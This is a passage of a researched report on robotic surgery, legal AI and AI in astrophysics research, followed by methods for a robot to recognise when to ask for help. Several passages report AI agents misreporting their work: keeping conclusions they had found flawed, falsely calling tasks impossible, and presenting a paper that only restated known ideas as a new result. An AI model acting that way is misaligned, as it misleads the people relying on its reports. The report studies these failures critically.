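The scale also doesn't measure how difficult the work is. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made before the operation still fits during it. A robot that mills bone autonomously is therefore not close to operating on a soft organ like the gallbladder. Autonomous surgery still faces ethical and regulatory barriers and is largely confined to academic research, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026).

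### The SRT-H experiment

The best-known soft-tissue result comes from Johns Hopkins University, where Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot to do the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal without human control. According to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the upper of the system's two networks produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects one of them. The lower network receives only the selected instruction and produces the movements. Because the instructions are in words, a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

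Hansen and colleagues recorded the training data on a research version of the da Vinci. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, teleoperated the robot on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body and made more than 18,000 recordings, about 20 hours' worth. To repeat each step many times on one organ, they used clips that did not lock and stopped short of closing the scissors. They placed a real clip or made a real cut only in the last recording. They also deliberately started some recordings from bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then recovered.

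The phase has 17 steps. The robot first grips the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the first tube and cuts it, returning to its starting position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats these eight steps on the second tube.

The robot completed the phase without human intervention on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. It made mistakes and corrected them. In one case the robot was aiming the clip applier at both tubes at once, and the upper network redirected it to one. In others the applier overshot the tube or the gripper missed the gallbladder. The robot also coped with red dye that imitated blood, which had not appeared in its training. Electronics360 reports that the robot was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

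Eight successes are still a small sample. A robot that failed three times in ten would have about a 6 percent chance of completing eight in a row.

The conditions were also much easier than in a patient. Before the robot started, people had dissected the tissue and exposed both tubes. In the training sessions, a third robot arm held the organ still, a rack supported it from below and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. The tests probably used the same arrangement, in which case the robot never had to deal with a slipping organ or a leaking duct. Dye can change the colour of the scene, but it can't reproduce continued bleeding from a cut vessel.

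Electronics360 overstates the result by writing that the robot could perform gallbladder surgery with 100 percent accuracy. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, said that such robots "truly understand surgical procedures" (Periop Leader, 2025). The robot's correction of the clip aimed at two tubes is some evidence for this, because it had to recognise a mistake in relation to the goal. But understanding the procedure would also mean recognising an artery in the wrong place, and Hansen and colleagues left gallbladders with unusual anatomy out of the training data. A tenth of patients have such anatomy, and a hospital could not exclude them.

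### Operations on living animals

Robots had operated autonomously on living animals before SRT-H. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which joined two ends of bowel in four pigs and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. STAR relied on planning software written by engineers and on markers attached to the tissue. A later system trained in simulation did three assisting tasks in a live animal, including holding tissue aside and picking up gauze.

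Yee and colleagues went further in September 2026 with a robot that learned from surgeons' recorded movements and cut living tissue with an electric current. They attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes, on four living rabbits. They tested the trained network on four other rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms.

In each test, a surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the robot and pressed a key to start each stage, such as lifting the appendix or cutting. The robot moved the instruments and switched on the current if several safety checks passed. It removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits, after controlling the instruments for 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, the controller stopped it before it touched the tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four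 rabbits survived the week of observation.

The rabbit robot, which cut living tissue, fits level 2 best because the surgeon decided what it should do next. Yee and colleagues had intended software to recognise the stage of the operation from the endoscope's images, but its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6 percent of the time. SRT-H chose its own steps, but it worked on dead tissue.

Other operations have received less attention. Most research on autonomous tumour removal has achieved only the first cut into the surface, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*. To remove a tumour, the robot must also judge how much healthy tissue to take with the tumour.

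### Foundation models for surgery

A general robot foundation model is a poor starting point for surgery. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, cite a suturing test in which π0 and two other general VLAs did much worse than a network trained from scratch on about six hours of suturing. They attribute this to surgery being too different from the tasks in general robot data. Surgical instruments handle soft tissue, the images come through an endoscope, and many actions can't be undone.

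Nelson and colleagues therefore assembled a dataset from more than 50 institutions, with 780 hours of video paired with instrument movements from 20 kinds of robot. It includes 499 hours of operations on people, nearly all from one company's teleoperated surgical robot. They used the surgical part of the data to train GR00T-H, a surgical version of one of NVIDIA's VLAs.

GR00T-H completed a suture on a silicone pad in 5 of 20 attempts, while the three models it was compared with completed none. It picked up the needle and passed it between instruments in all 20 attempts, but then drove it through the pad in only 12. On pork belly, Nelson and colleagues tested 29 steps separately, ten times each, and the average success rate was 64 percent. GR00T-H tied knots perfectly, but the two steps for cutting the thread succeeded only two and three times out of ten. If these two steps were independent,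 they alone would limit complete sutures to about 6 percent of attempts.

Nelson and colleagues have not tried the model on living tissue, and they state that it cannot detect tearing tissue, a failed instrument or a patient who moves. Training on surgical data did not make it useful for every operation. In the rabbit project's simulator, Yee and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T-H and tested 24 versions of it, and none closed an instrument on the appendix.

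### Humanoids in the operating room

Every humanoid operation described here so far was teleoperated, so the results show what the robot's body can do. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, February 2026) reports that a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, held the endoscope while a surgeon opened a sinus in a cadaver. A person controlled the robot throughout.

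Liang and colleagues then used a G1 to remove the gallbladders of two living pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the instruments from a console, although ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries* (2026) reported that humanoid robots had "performed two surgeries". Human assistants did most of the bedside work, and a second humanoid briefly held the camera and some tissue.

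In bench tests, the G1 fell far short of a surgical robot. Its instrument stayed within about 1.3 mm of a straight line but deviated by about 10 mm when following a circle 80 mm across. Liang and colleagues attribute much of this error to the instruments, which were made for human hands and whose exact dimensions they had to measure themselves. The robot lagged behind the surgeon's hand by about 156 milliseconds, slightly more than the 150 that engineers consider desirable.

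They also compared the G1 with other methods on a standard exercise for surgical trainees, moving six small objects between pegs. Thirteen surgeons averaged 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the G1 and 878 by hand. The comparison with hand surgery is weak because the surgeons had only about five minutes to practise with unusual jointed instruments, and the exercise normally has a limit of 300 seconds.

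In the first pig, the surgeon controlled the robot for 56 minutes, and staff had to position or recalibrate it eight times. In the second, the surgeon controlled it for 32 minutes, and staff had to do this four times. The robot overheated at times, and its limited reach and strength required frequent repositioning. No suitable clip applier was available, so people placed the clips by hand. In the second pig, some bile spilled and the liver bled, but the team controlled both. Staff covered the robot's arms with gloves, but this would not be sterile enough for surgery on people. Four members of the surgical team rated the robot's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average.

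A general-purpose surgical robot does not need to be humanoid. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian teleoperated robot arms for about half an hour to free a pig's gallbladder. The system stalled for 3.7 minutes until someone restarted the software.

| Experiment | Tissue | Who controlled the instruments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pig gallbladders outside the body | The robot, including the choice of step | Clipping and cutting in 8 of 8 |
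| Yee and colleagues | Living rabbits | The robot, with a surgeon choosing the stage | Appendix removed in 3 of 4 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pork belly | The robot, one step at a time | 64 percent average over 29 steps |
| Cho and colleagues | A cadaver | A teleoperator for the endoscope, a surgeon for the operation | Endoscope held throughout |
| Liang and colleagues | Living pigs | A surgeon, by teleoperation | Gallbladder removed in 2 of 2, with clips placed by hand |
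| *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* | A living pig | A veterinarian, by teleoperation | Gallbladder freed, with one software restart |

### How surgeons prove their competence

A trainee surgeon operates under a senior surgeon's supervision for years, at first doing parts of an operation and later all of it. Examiners test the trainee's knowledge and judgement, and practical tests such as the peg exercise measure basic skill. A hospital then gives permission for particular procedures, so a surgeon who may remove gallbladders needs separate permission to operate on hearts. Colleagues review the surgeon's complications and deaths and can restrict that permission.

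These methods assume that a surgeon's skills stay roughly the same from one day to the next. A robot's software can change overnight, and the change can be harmful even when it looks like an improvement. Yee and colleagues found this when they retrained progressively more of their robot's vision network. The network became better at predicting the surgeons' movements in recordings it had not been trained on, but in simulation the share of attempts in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its pivot point rose from 6 to 69 percent. An engineer who compared the versions using only the recordings would have chosen the most dangerous one.

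Examinations are the weakest evidence of a robot surgeon's competence. A person who passes the peg exercise has also spent years in operating theatres, so the examiner can assume many abilities that the exercise does not measure, whereas a robot might have trained only on pegs. A written examination measures only knowledge. Both tests could still be useful as quick checks that an update has not damaged a known skill.

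Supervised operations are much better evidence if the hospital records which software and instruments the robot used. The evidence applies only to that version, because retraining can damage old skills. Even without an update, worn instruments or a replacement camera can change how a robot performs, as appeared to happen with one of the models that Nelson and colleagues tested.

Robots have an advantage here because hospitals that use identical robots with the same software can combine their results, while each surgeon has to build up a separate record. But the robots being identical also means that a fault in one is probably present in all of them.

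Permission for specific procedures is the easiest part of the human system to adapt. A hospital could permit one software version to clip and cut with one set of instruments, and withdraw permission if the software, procedure or instruments change. Outcome reviews would also work, and a robot's logs could make them more precise. Yee and colleagues, for example, were able to check that the cutting instrument was closed at every recorded moment when the robot applied current. But some complications appear only days after an operation, so if a supplier updated the software every week, hospitals would always be using a version whose outcomes nobody yet knew.

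### From one step to a whole operation

Clipping and cutting are a small part of removing a gallbladder, so a robot that has mastered them has yet to attempt most of the operation. In the two pigs operated on with the humanoid, the surgeon spent 56 minutes at the console for the first and 32 for the second. Clipping and cutting took about 4 and 3 of those minutes, and separating the gallbladder from the liver took 32 and 23.

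The next evidence would have to come from living animals, as Nelson and colleagues also conclude for their own model. One fixed version of the software would need to do the whole operation, with nobody resetting the instruments between stages, because a poor dissection makes the clipping harder. Researchers would also have to use unselected animals, including the tenth or so with unusual anatomy. In some of these, the robot should ideally stop before placing a clip and hand over to a surgeon. The scoring would therefore have to count such a stop as a success and a clip on the wrong tube as a failure, even if it was neatly placed.

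The tests should also include emergencies. Researchers could cause a controlled bleed, let a clip slip or disable an instrument, then measure the time until a surgeon has control and a clear path to the patient. Repositioning the humanoid usually took at least three minutes, and the stalled robot arms took 3.7 minutes. Either delay could be fatal if a large vessel were bleeding.

If the animal results were good, trials in people could start with the robot only clipping, while a surgeon does everything else and is ready to take over. Researchers would compare its complications with those of surgeons doing the same step, and follow patients long enough to find leaks that appear after they go home. The robot would then need separate evidence for each further stage. Even a thousand successful clippings would be little evidence that it could dissect, because a surgeon would already have found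 the right tubes each time.

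## The robot as lawyer and as astrophysicist

Lawyers and astrophysicists work mostly by reading, reasoning and writing, so nearly all of a robot's competence in either profession would come from a language model. The robot would need a body to appear in court or repair a telescope, but most astrophysicists do their daily work entirely on computers, as Ye, Yuan and colleagues note in *ReplicationBench* (2025). Tests of AI in these professions therefore test software without a robot body.

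The same error rate is usually more dangerous in law than in astrophysics, because legal mistakes are often harder to catch before anyone relies on the work. A flaw in a contract may go unnoticed for years, until a dispute has already cost the client money. The judge or the other side may be the first to notice a mistake in a court filing. An astrophysicist can often test a calculation first, for example by running it on simulated data with a known answer.

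### Legal research

To research a legal question, a lawyer finds the statutes and court decisions that govern it, checks that they are still in force and works out what they mean together. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this work with 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. Every question has a reference answer and a checklist of about nine points that a correct answer must contain.

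Thirteen language models, all released between February and June 2026, had up to three hours to answer each question using web search and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it met every item on the checklist and its citations were valid.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 percent of its answers passing, compared with 12.6 percent for the weakest model. It also earned 85.4 percent of the available points, so many of its failed answers were largely correct. Without the search tools, its pass rate dropped to 8.7 percent. Most of its passing answers therefore depended on looking up the law during the task, which counts against the versadroid's second assumption, that expertise can be stored and loaded in advance.

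The pass mark is strict, but the lawyers who wrote the checklists considered every item necessary. In 29.5 percent of answers, the models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted items, such as the central legal conclusion. Most other failures involved a missing statute, rule or interpretation. Some of the failures are debatable, since lawyers who graded the same items agreed only about 83 percent of the time. The leaderboard also has no scores for human lawyers, who might miss items too when busy.

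If checklist items failed independently, a model that met 85 percent of them would meet all nine items on a checklist about 23 percent of the time. Opus 4.8 did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in certain questions, just as the household robot's were in dim homes. Averaged over all the models, 44.2 percent of answers passed in health law but only 14.9 percent in family law. The models also did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, some of them conflicting. A law firm could use such figures to decide which answers to review most closely.

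*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best pass rate on this benchmark rose from 48 percent in July 2026 to 55 percent in October. The July figure is already higher than any in the original benchmark paper, so the two sets of results may not be strictly comparable.

Specialised legal products are not necessarily better than general models. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, 2026) checked two commercial tools against a survey of US law that people had compiled by hand over several months. Westlaw's tool was 58 percent accurate and LexisNexis's 64 percent. An ordinary system that retrieves documents and passes them to a language model had earlier scored 70 percent on the survey's yes-or-no questions.

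### Invented citations in court

A language model writes by predicting plausible text, so it can produce a convincing case name, court and date that belong to no real case. The best-known early example is a US lawsuit against the airline Avianca. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts how the lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then tried to hide how they had found them.

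Early error rates were very high. Dahl and colleagues (2024), cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), asked general chatbots about federal court cases and found invented content in 58 to 88 percent of answers, depending on the model. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found rates of 17 to 33 percent for specialised research tools, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

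The number of court cases is still growing quickly. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material, usually fake citations:

| Date | Cases in the database | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184, of which 1,492 in the US | Vaquill |

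The first count comes from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, the second from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the third from Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Between June and October, the database grew by about five cases a day. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives a higher total of over 2,293, but the date of that total is unclear.

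These counts cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The database could grow because AI use spreads or judges become more vigilant, even if the models are improving. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fake citations that no court noticed.

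Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers whose filings contain fake citations still win because they were right on the merits. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned that such mistakes waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and may harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on invented opinions.

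Software can help find fake citations, but it raises many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 55 percent. Together, these figures imply that only about 41 percent of its alarms were correct. A lawyer would still have to check each alarm, and people without a subscription to a commercial legal database may be unable to.

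Even so, an invented case is among the easiest legal errors to catch, because anyone with the right database can check whether it exists. A model's misreading of a real case is harder to catch, because someone has to read the case. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, a bad citation was the only fault in 4.3 percent of answers, while far more answers failed because they left out or misstated the law. Invented cases, which attract the most attention in court, are therefore probably a small part of the problem.

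### Drafting

A lawyer who drafts a contract or a court filing has to turn the law and the client's wishes into a document that will hold up later. In the latest scores Zhang and colleagues collected for this kind of work, the best system fully completed about 25 percent of tasks on a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, in October 2026, up from about 7 percent in May. Each task includes a fixed set of documents from a client's matter, so the system does not have to find the relevant papers.

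Partial scores are again much higher. In a separate evaluation of Harvey's benchmark, the best model without extra software met about 83 percent of the individual requirements. On two other benchmarks, the best models scored 58 percent at reviewing contracts and 50 percent at "redlining", or marking changes to a contract during a negotiation. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for micro1, which helped make these two benchmarks, though Harvey's results support the same conclusion.

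A system that completes a quarter of its tasks can still save a lawyer time. Suppose a document takes a lawyer four hours to write, while an AI draft takes one hour to check and two more to repair if it is defective. With a 25 percent success rate, the average is two and a half hours per document. This saving depends on the lawyer recognising bad drafts. A client using the system alone would receive a defective document three times out of four and might not find out until they had to rely on it.

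### Advice

Clients often arrive with an incomplete story and a mistaken idea of the law. A tenant may ask how to sue a landlord for breaking a lease when the real problem is a missed notice period. A good lawyer asks about the notice before discussing the lawsuit. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model bases its answer on the user's mistaken premise.

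A benchmark of well-formed questions cannot detect this failure, because lawyers have already identified the issue in each question. Drozdov and colleagues chose questions with objective answers, so they left out client counselling, negotiation and strategy. A model could therefore answer every benchmark question correctly and still give harmful advice to someone who asked the wrong question.

Chatbots can also be confidently wrong, and a client who knows no law has little to judge their advice by except how sure they sound. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that had since been amended.

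More people may be relying on such advice. Zhang and colleagues report that 16.8 percent of US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer in 2025. The share had stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades. They estimate that it rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The rise coincided with the spread of chatbots, but they leave the exact cause open. They also cite evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often, possibly because the complaints are badly drafted or because people bring weak claims that no lawyer would have taken.

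### Advocacy and the "robot lawyer"

In court, a lawyer has to answer a judge's questions on the spot, notice when a witness contradicts an earlier statement, and drop an argument that is going badly. None of the benchmarks described here tests these skills. DoNotPay, a US subscription service, planned to use its AI in a physical courtroom but dropped the idea in early 2023 after threats from state bar associations, according to Gizmodo.

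DoNotPay also sold legal documents and advice under the slogan "the world's first robot lawyer", although its product was a chatbot. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint alleging that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" worked at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

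The company had nevertheless promised customers perfectly valid legal documents. Its website attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* a quotation that compared the product favourably with human lawyers. The words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosts for young people, as FTC commissioner Ferguson noted in a statement on the case.

In a settlement that the FTC made final in early 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The settlement also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service can replace any professional. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company admitted no liability. A spokesperson said the complaint concerned services it had discontinued long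 before and a few hundred customers. DoNotPay had already settled a lawsuit from a customer who found some of its documents too poorly drafted to use.

In a letter about the case, the FTC (2025) describes the charge as one of unsubstantiated claims. The case is therefore good evidence that nobody had measured how well the product worked, but it does not show how often its documents were wrong. The company could have measured this by giving the same legal problems to its software and to practising lawyers, then asking other lawyers to grade the results without knowing which came from the software. The 2026 benchmarks do not include this comparison either, so their scores could not support a claim that a system matches a human lawyer.

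### From olympiad problems to published papers

Language models have done extremely well in astrophysics exams. In *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five models on four years of exams from the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics, which has 200 to 300 participants a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 84.2 percent on theory and 88.5 percent on data analysis. It beat the best student in three of the four theory exams, including one held after the models' training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers to that exam.

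The models were weakest at geometry and at picturing objects in space. Pinheiro and colleagues left out the olympiad's third exam because the models had no way to take it. In that exam students use instruments and observe the sky, so it is the part of the competition for which a robot would need its body.

Ye and colleagues tested something closer to research. They worked with the original scientists to divide 20 published astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, such as counting the stars that meet certain conditions or calculating the masses at which black holes are most common. An expert would need a few minutes for the easiest tasks and several weeks for the hardest. The models received the data and each paper with its key results removed, and had up to six hours to recompute the missing numbers.

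The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22 percent. GPT-5, which had outscored almost every student at the olympiad, scored 18 percent. The models often left out steps that a specialist would know to include, or swapped a difficult method for a simpler one. They also tended to stop early. GPT-5's median run lasted 18 minutes, and some models wrongly reported that a task was impossible. Ye and colleagues warn that a non-expert might not notice many of these errors.

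Their results are for models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but tests from 2026 suggest that reproducing research is still hard. *PRBench* (2026), published in March, covers 30 physics papers. The best system scored 34 percent overall, and no system reproduced a paper from start to finish. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, covers 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best system earned 59 percent of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14 percent of the tasks.

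Rerunning a paper's code is much easier. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests this in other fields, and its organisers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did very well with improved software around it. The hard part seems to be rebuilding a method from a written description, which leaves out much that its readers already know.

### Spotting a faulty instrument

An examiner makes sure that a problem has an answer, that the data are sufficient and that the instrument works as described, so a student who doubted the instrument would only lose time. Astronomers doing research have no such assurances, and doubting the instrument often saves them from a false discovery.

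Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, describe a failure of this kind. They asked AI agents (language models that can run programs and search for data) to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study relied on Gaia, a space telescope that measures parallax, the tiny shift in a star's apparent position as Earth moves round the Sun. Gaia's parallaxes are slightly too small, so the study cited a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds. With that correction, a star's distance in kiloparsecs (one is about 3,260 light years) is

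$$d = \frac{1}{\varpi + 0.02}$$

where $\varpi$ is the measured parallax in milliarcseconds. The correction sounds negligible, but these stars are so far away that their parallaxes are tiny too. A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 would be 8 kiloparsecs away without the correction and 6.9 with it.

The agents read the 0.02 in the paper but did not recognise that it affected the result they were calculating. Wang and colleagues then had them try every combination of three ways to select the stars, two ways to mask the sky, and including or omitting the correction. All 12 analyses ran without an error message. They gave values from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs for the spread of the stars, and only one, which included the correction, matched the published value of about 2.7. The agents connected the 0.02 to their result only after seeing how much the correction changed it.

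The preprint does not yet name the models it used, so its findings may not apply to the best current ones. The paper is also partly to blame because it did not fully specify its method. Still, a program that finishes without an error message can easily be mistaken for a correct analysis. To discover Gaia's offset, astronomers had to suspect the instrument and think of objects that would reveal the fault. They used quasars, which are so distant that their true parallax is practically zero.

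Even an agent that notices a problem may ignore it. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) cites a test of 800 attempts at tasks from published papers. In 82.5 percent of the analyses, the agent identified a flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. The pipeline therefore checks the numbers that agents report instead of relying on instructions to be careful.

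### Choosing a question

Astronomers have to choose questions that are worth asking and that the available data can answer. Olympiads and paper reproduction cannot test this skill, because the organisers or the original scientists have already chosen the questions. *Reconstruction* (2026) comes closer by giving models the works that a paper cites and asking them to work out its research idea. But a perfect score would only show that a model can recover ideas that scientists had already decided to pursue.

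Two tests by the astronomer Antonio Rodriguez show how much difference human guidance can make. *An LLM in Two Discovery Experiments for Extreme Astrophysics* describes how he used a language model to look for a rare type of close double star containing a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star. In the first test, the model received 29 spectra, one of them from such a star. Without any hints, it wrote a program that ranked the right one first. In the second, it had to search a catalogue of 1,487,933 sources. Only after eight rounds of one-sentence hints about what such stars are like did it narrow these to 30 candidates, with a known example in third place. Rodriguez says the work has led to a new discovery.

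### What astronomers have accepted

Astronomers have begun to use results obtained with AI. Alyssa Goodman of the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts had struggled for years to separate the motion of a galaxy's spiral arms from other patterns in her data. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) reports that ChatGPT solved the problem in minutes and that her group planned several papers on the resulting map. Goodman chose the problem herself and knew enough to judge the answer.

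Her colleague Cecilia Garraffo had the opposite experience with a hard problem about rotating black holes. Claude claimed an interesting result and wrote an impressive-looking paper, but Garraffo found that it only restated existing ideas in complicated language. The paper might have misled someone with less expertise.

One case comes closer to a fully automated result. A 20-year-old in Chennai, India, wrote in a blog post that his software had conceived, carried out and written up a study of a distant radio source. By his account, a journal of the American Astronomical Society accepted the paper in March 2026 but later rejected it because he had not disclosed how he used AI. Even if his account is accurate, peer review does not establish that a result is correct, because reviewers usually read a paper without repeating the analysis.

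Theoretical physics offers a stronger example. Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT solved a problem about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, after 12 hours of computing. The physicist Andrew Strominger and his collaborators, who had been stuck on the problem, supplied the question and turned the answer into a preprint.

Checking could become the bottleneck, because even an error that is easy to check in principle can survive if nobody has the time or skill to look for it. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the society's journals, told Sokol that submissions have surged since language models became popular, which makes it harder to find reviewers. Some astronomers also worry that students who leave the tedious work to AI will never learn enough to catch its mistakes.

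### Surgery, law and astrophysics compared

The versadroid moves between its three professions as if they differed only in subject matter. They also differ in what a mistake costs and in how soon anyone can find it:

| | Surgery | Law | Astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a body | Essential, with millimetre precision | Small, mainly in court and at meetings | Small, mainly to build and repair instruments |
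| Speed of feedback | Seconds for bleeding, days for a leak | Days for a court filing, sometimes years for a contract | Minutes for a test on simulated data, sometimes years for a new observation |
| Reversibility of errors | Often permanent | An appeal or amendment can fix some errors, but not a missed deadline or a revealed secret | Usually correctable, though a missed observation of a brief event is lost |
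| Ease of checking | Difficult before the cut | Easy for the existence of a citation, hard for advice and strategy | Often easy for calculations, hard for hidden instrument faults and the choice of question |

The table describes typical work, and each profession has exceptions. A lawyer can discard a bad first draft without harming the client, and an astronomer who sends the wrong command to a space telescope could end its mission.

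These differences matter more than the success rates. An astrophysicist could use an agent that is wrong half the time if a reliable test exposes the bad results before publication. A lawyer can also use an unreliable research tool, but checking its work takes a lawyer's time, which reduces the saving. In both professions, a person can reject the machine's work before it affects anyone. But a surgical robot's work affects the patient as soon as it cuts, so a surgeon has to prevent errors or repair the damage during the operation.

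## How a robot can recognise work beyond its competence

A robot that meets work it cannot do should stop or ask for help before it causes harm. It can be out of its depth for three reasons, each of which calls for a different kind of help:

- The request may be ambiguous. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The person who made the request can settle this in a word.
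- The situation may be unfamiliar. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that has moved many lamps and pitchers could still pull this pitcher off the table. It needs to look from another angle or ask someone before it moves the lamp.
- The task may be too hard. A robot may understand that it has to open a plastic bag, and see the bag clearly, but be unable to separate the two sides. More information would not help, so a person has to open the bag by hand or by teleoperation.

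### Confidence and calibration

One approach is to ask the model how confident it is, or to read the probabilities it calculates for its own output. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds at about 80 percent of the tasks to which it gives 80 percent confidence. Chatbots can be poorly calibrated, as Meta AI's confident errors in contract law showed. Calibration is also not enough. A robot that succeeds at 70 percent of its tasks and reports 70 percent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which tasks to hand over.

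In a VLA trained by imitation, a high probability means that a movement is typical of the recordings, not that it will succeed. Reaching for the metal bowl may be typical even when the user meant the plastic one. The network also produces probabilities in unfamiliar scenes, based on what it learned from other scenes. Even if a robot makes the typical movement for opening a bag, it can fail because the plastic clings.

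*SAFE* (2025) tested four ways of turning these probabilities into a warning score, using two VLAs that represent movements as tokens. It measured how often a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by guessing. The methods' averages ranged from 48 to 56 percent on known tasks, where some did no better than guessing, and from 54 to 62 percent on new ones.

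### Asking when more than one option remains

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence into a rule for asking, with a limit on the error rate. Ren and colleagues applied it to a language model that plans a robot's next step:

1. The model receives the user's request and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
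2. The model then answers its own multiple-choice question. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in each option.
3. Before the robot starts work, engineers run these two steps on a set of calibration examples for which people have marked the correct option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct option, so a high score means that the model had nearly ruled out the right answer.
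4. The engineers set a threshold that most of the calibration scores do not exceed.
5. At work, the robot calculates the same score for every option and keeps those at or below the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With $N$ calibration examples and an error target of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

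and the brackets mean rounding up. For 199 examples and a 10 percent target, $k$ is 200 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 180th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.52 to the plastic bowl and 0.38 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.95, the robot would go ahead.

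The rule works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 199 examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The robot discards the correct option only if that score is above the threshold, which can happen in at most 20 of the 200 places.

This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. If it is inaccurate, the robot asks for help more often rather than making more errors. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was biased towards options D and E. It still met an 85 percent target in their kitchen scenarios, but it needed help with 86 percent of requests, compared with 67 percent for their main model, Google's PaLM 2.

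A job with several steps needs a stricter score, because each step affects what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues score the whole sequence by the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability, so the error target applies to the complete plan.

### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues tested the method on real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which it had only partial information about. A mobile robot in an office kitchen was asked to put objects in drawers and bins, and the requests were often ambiguous or could lead to unsafe actions.

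| | Sorting food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
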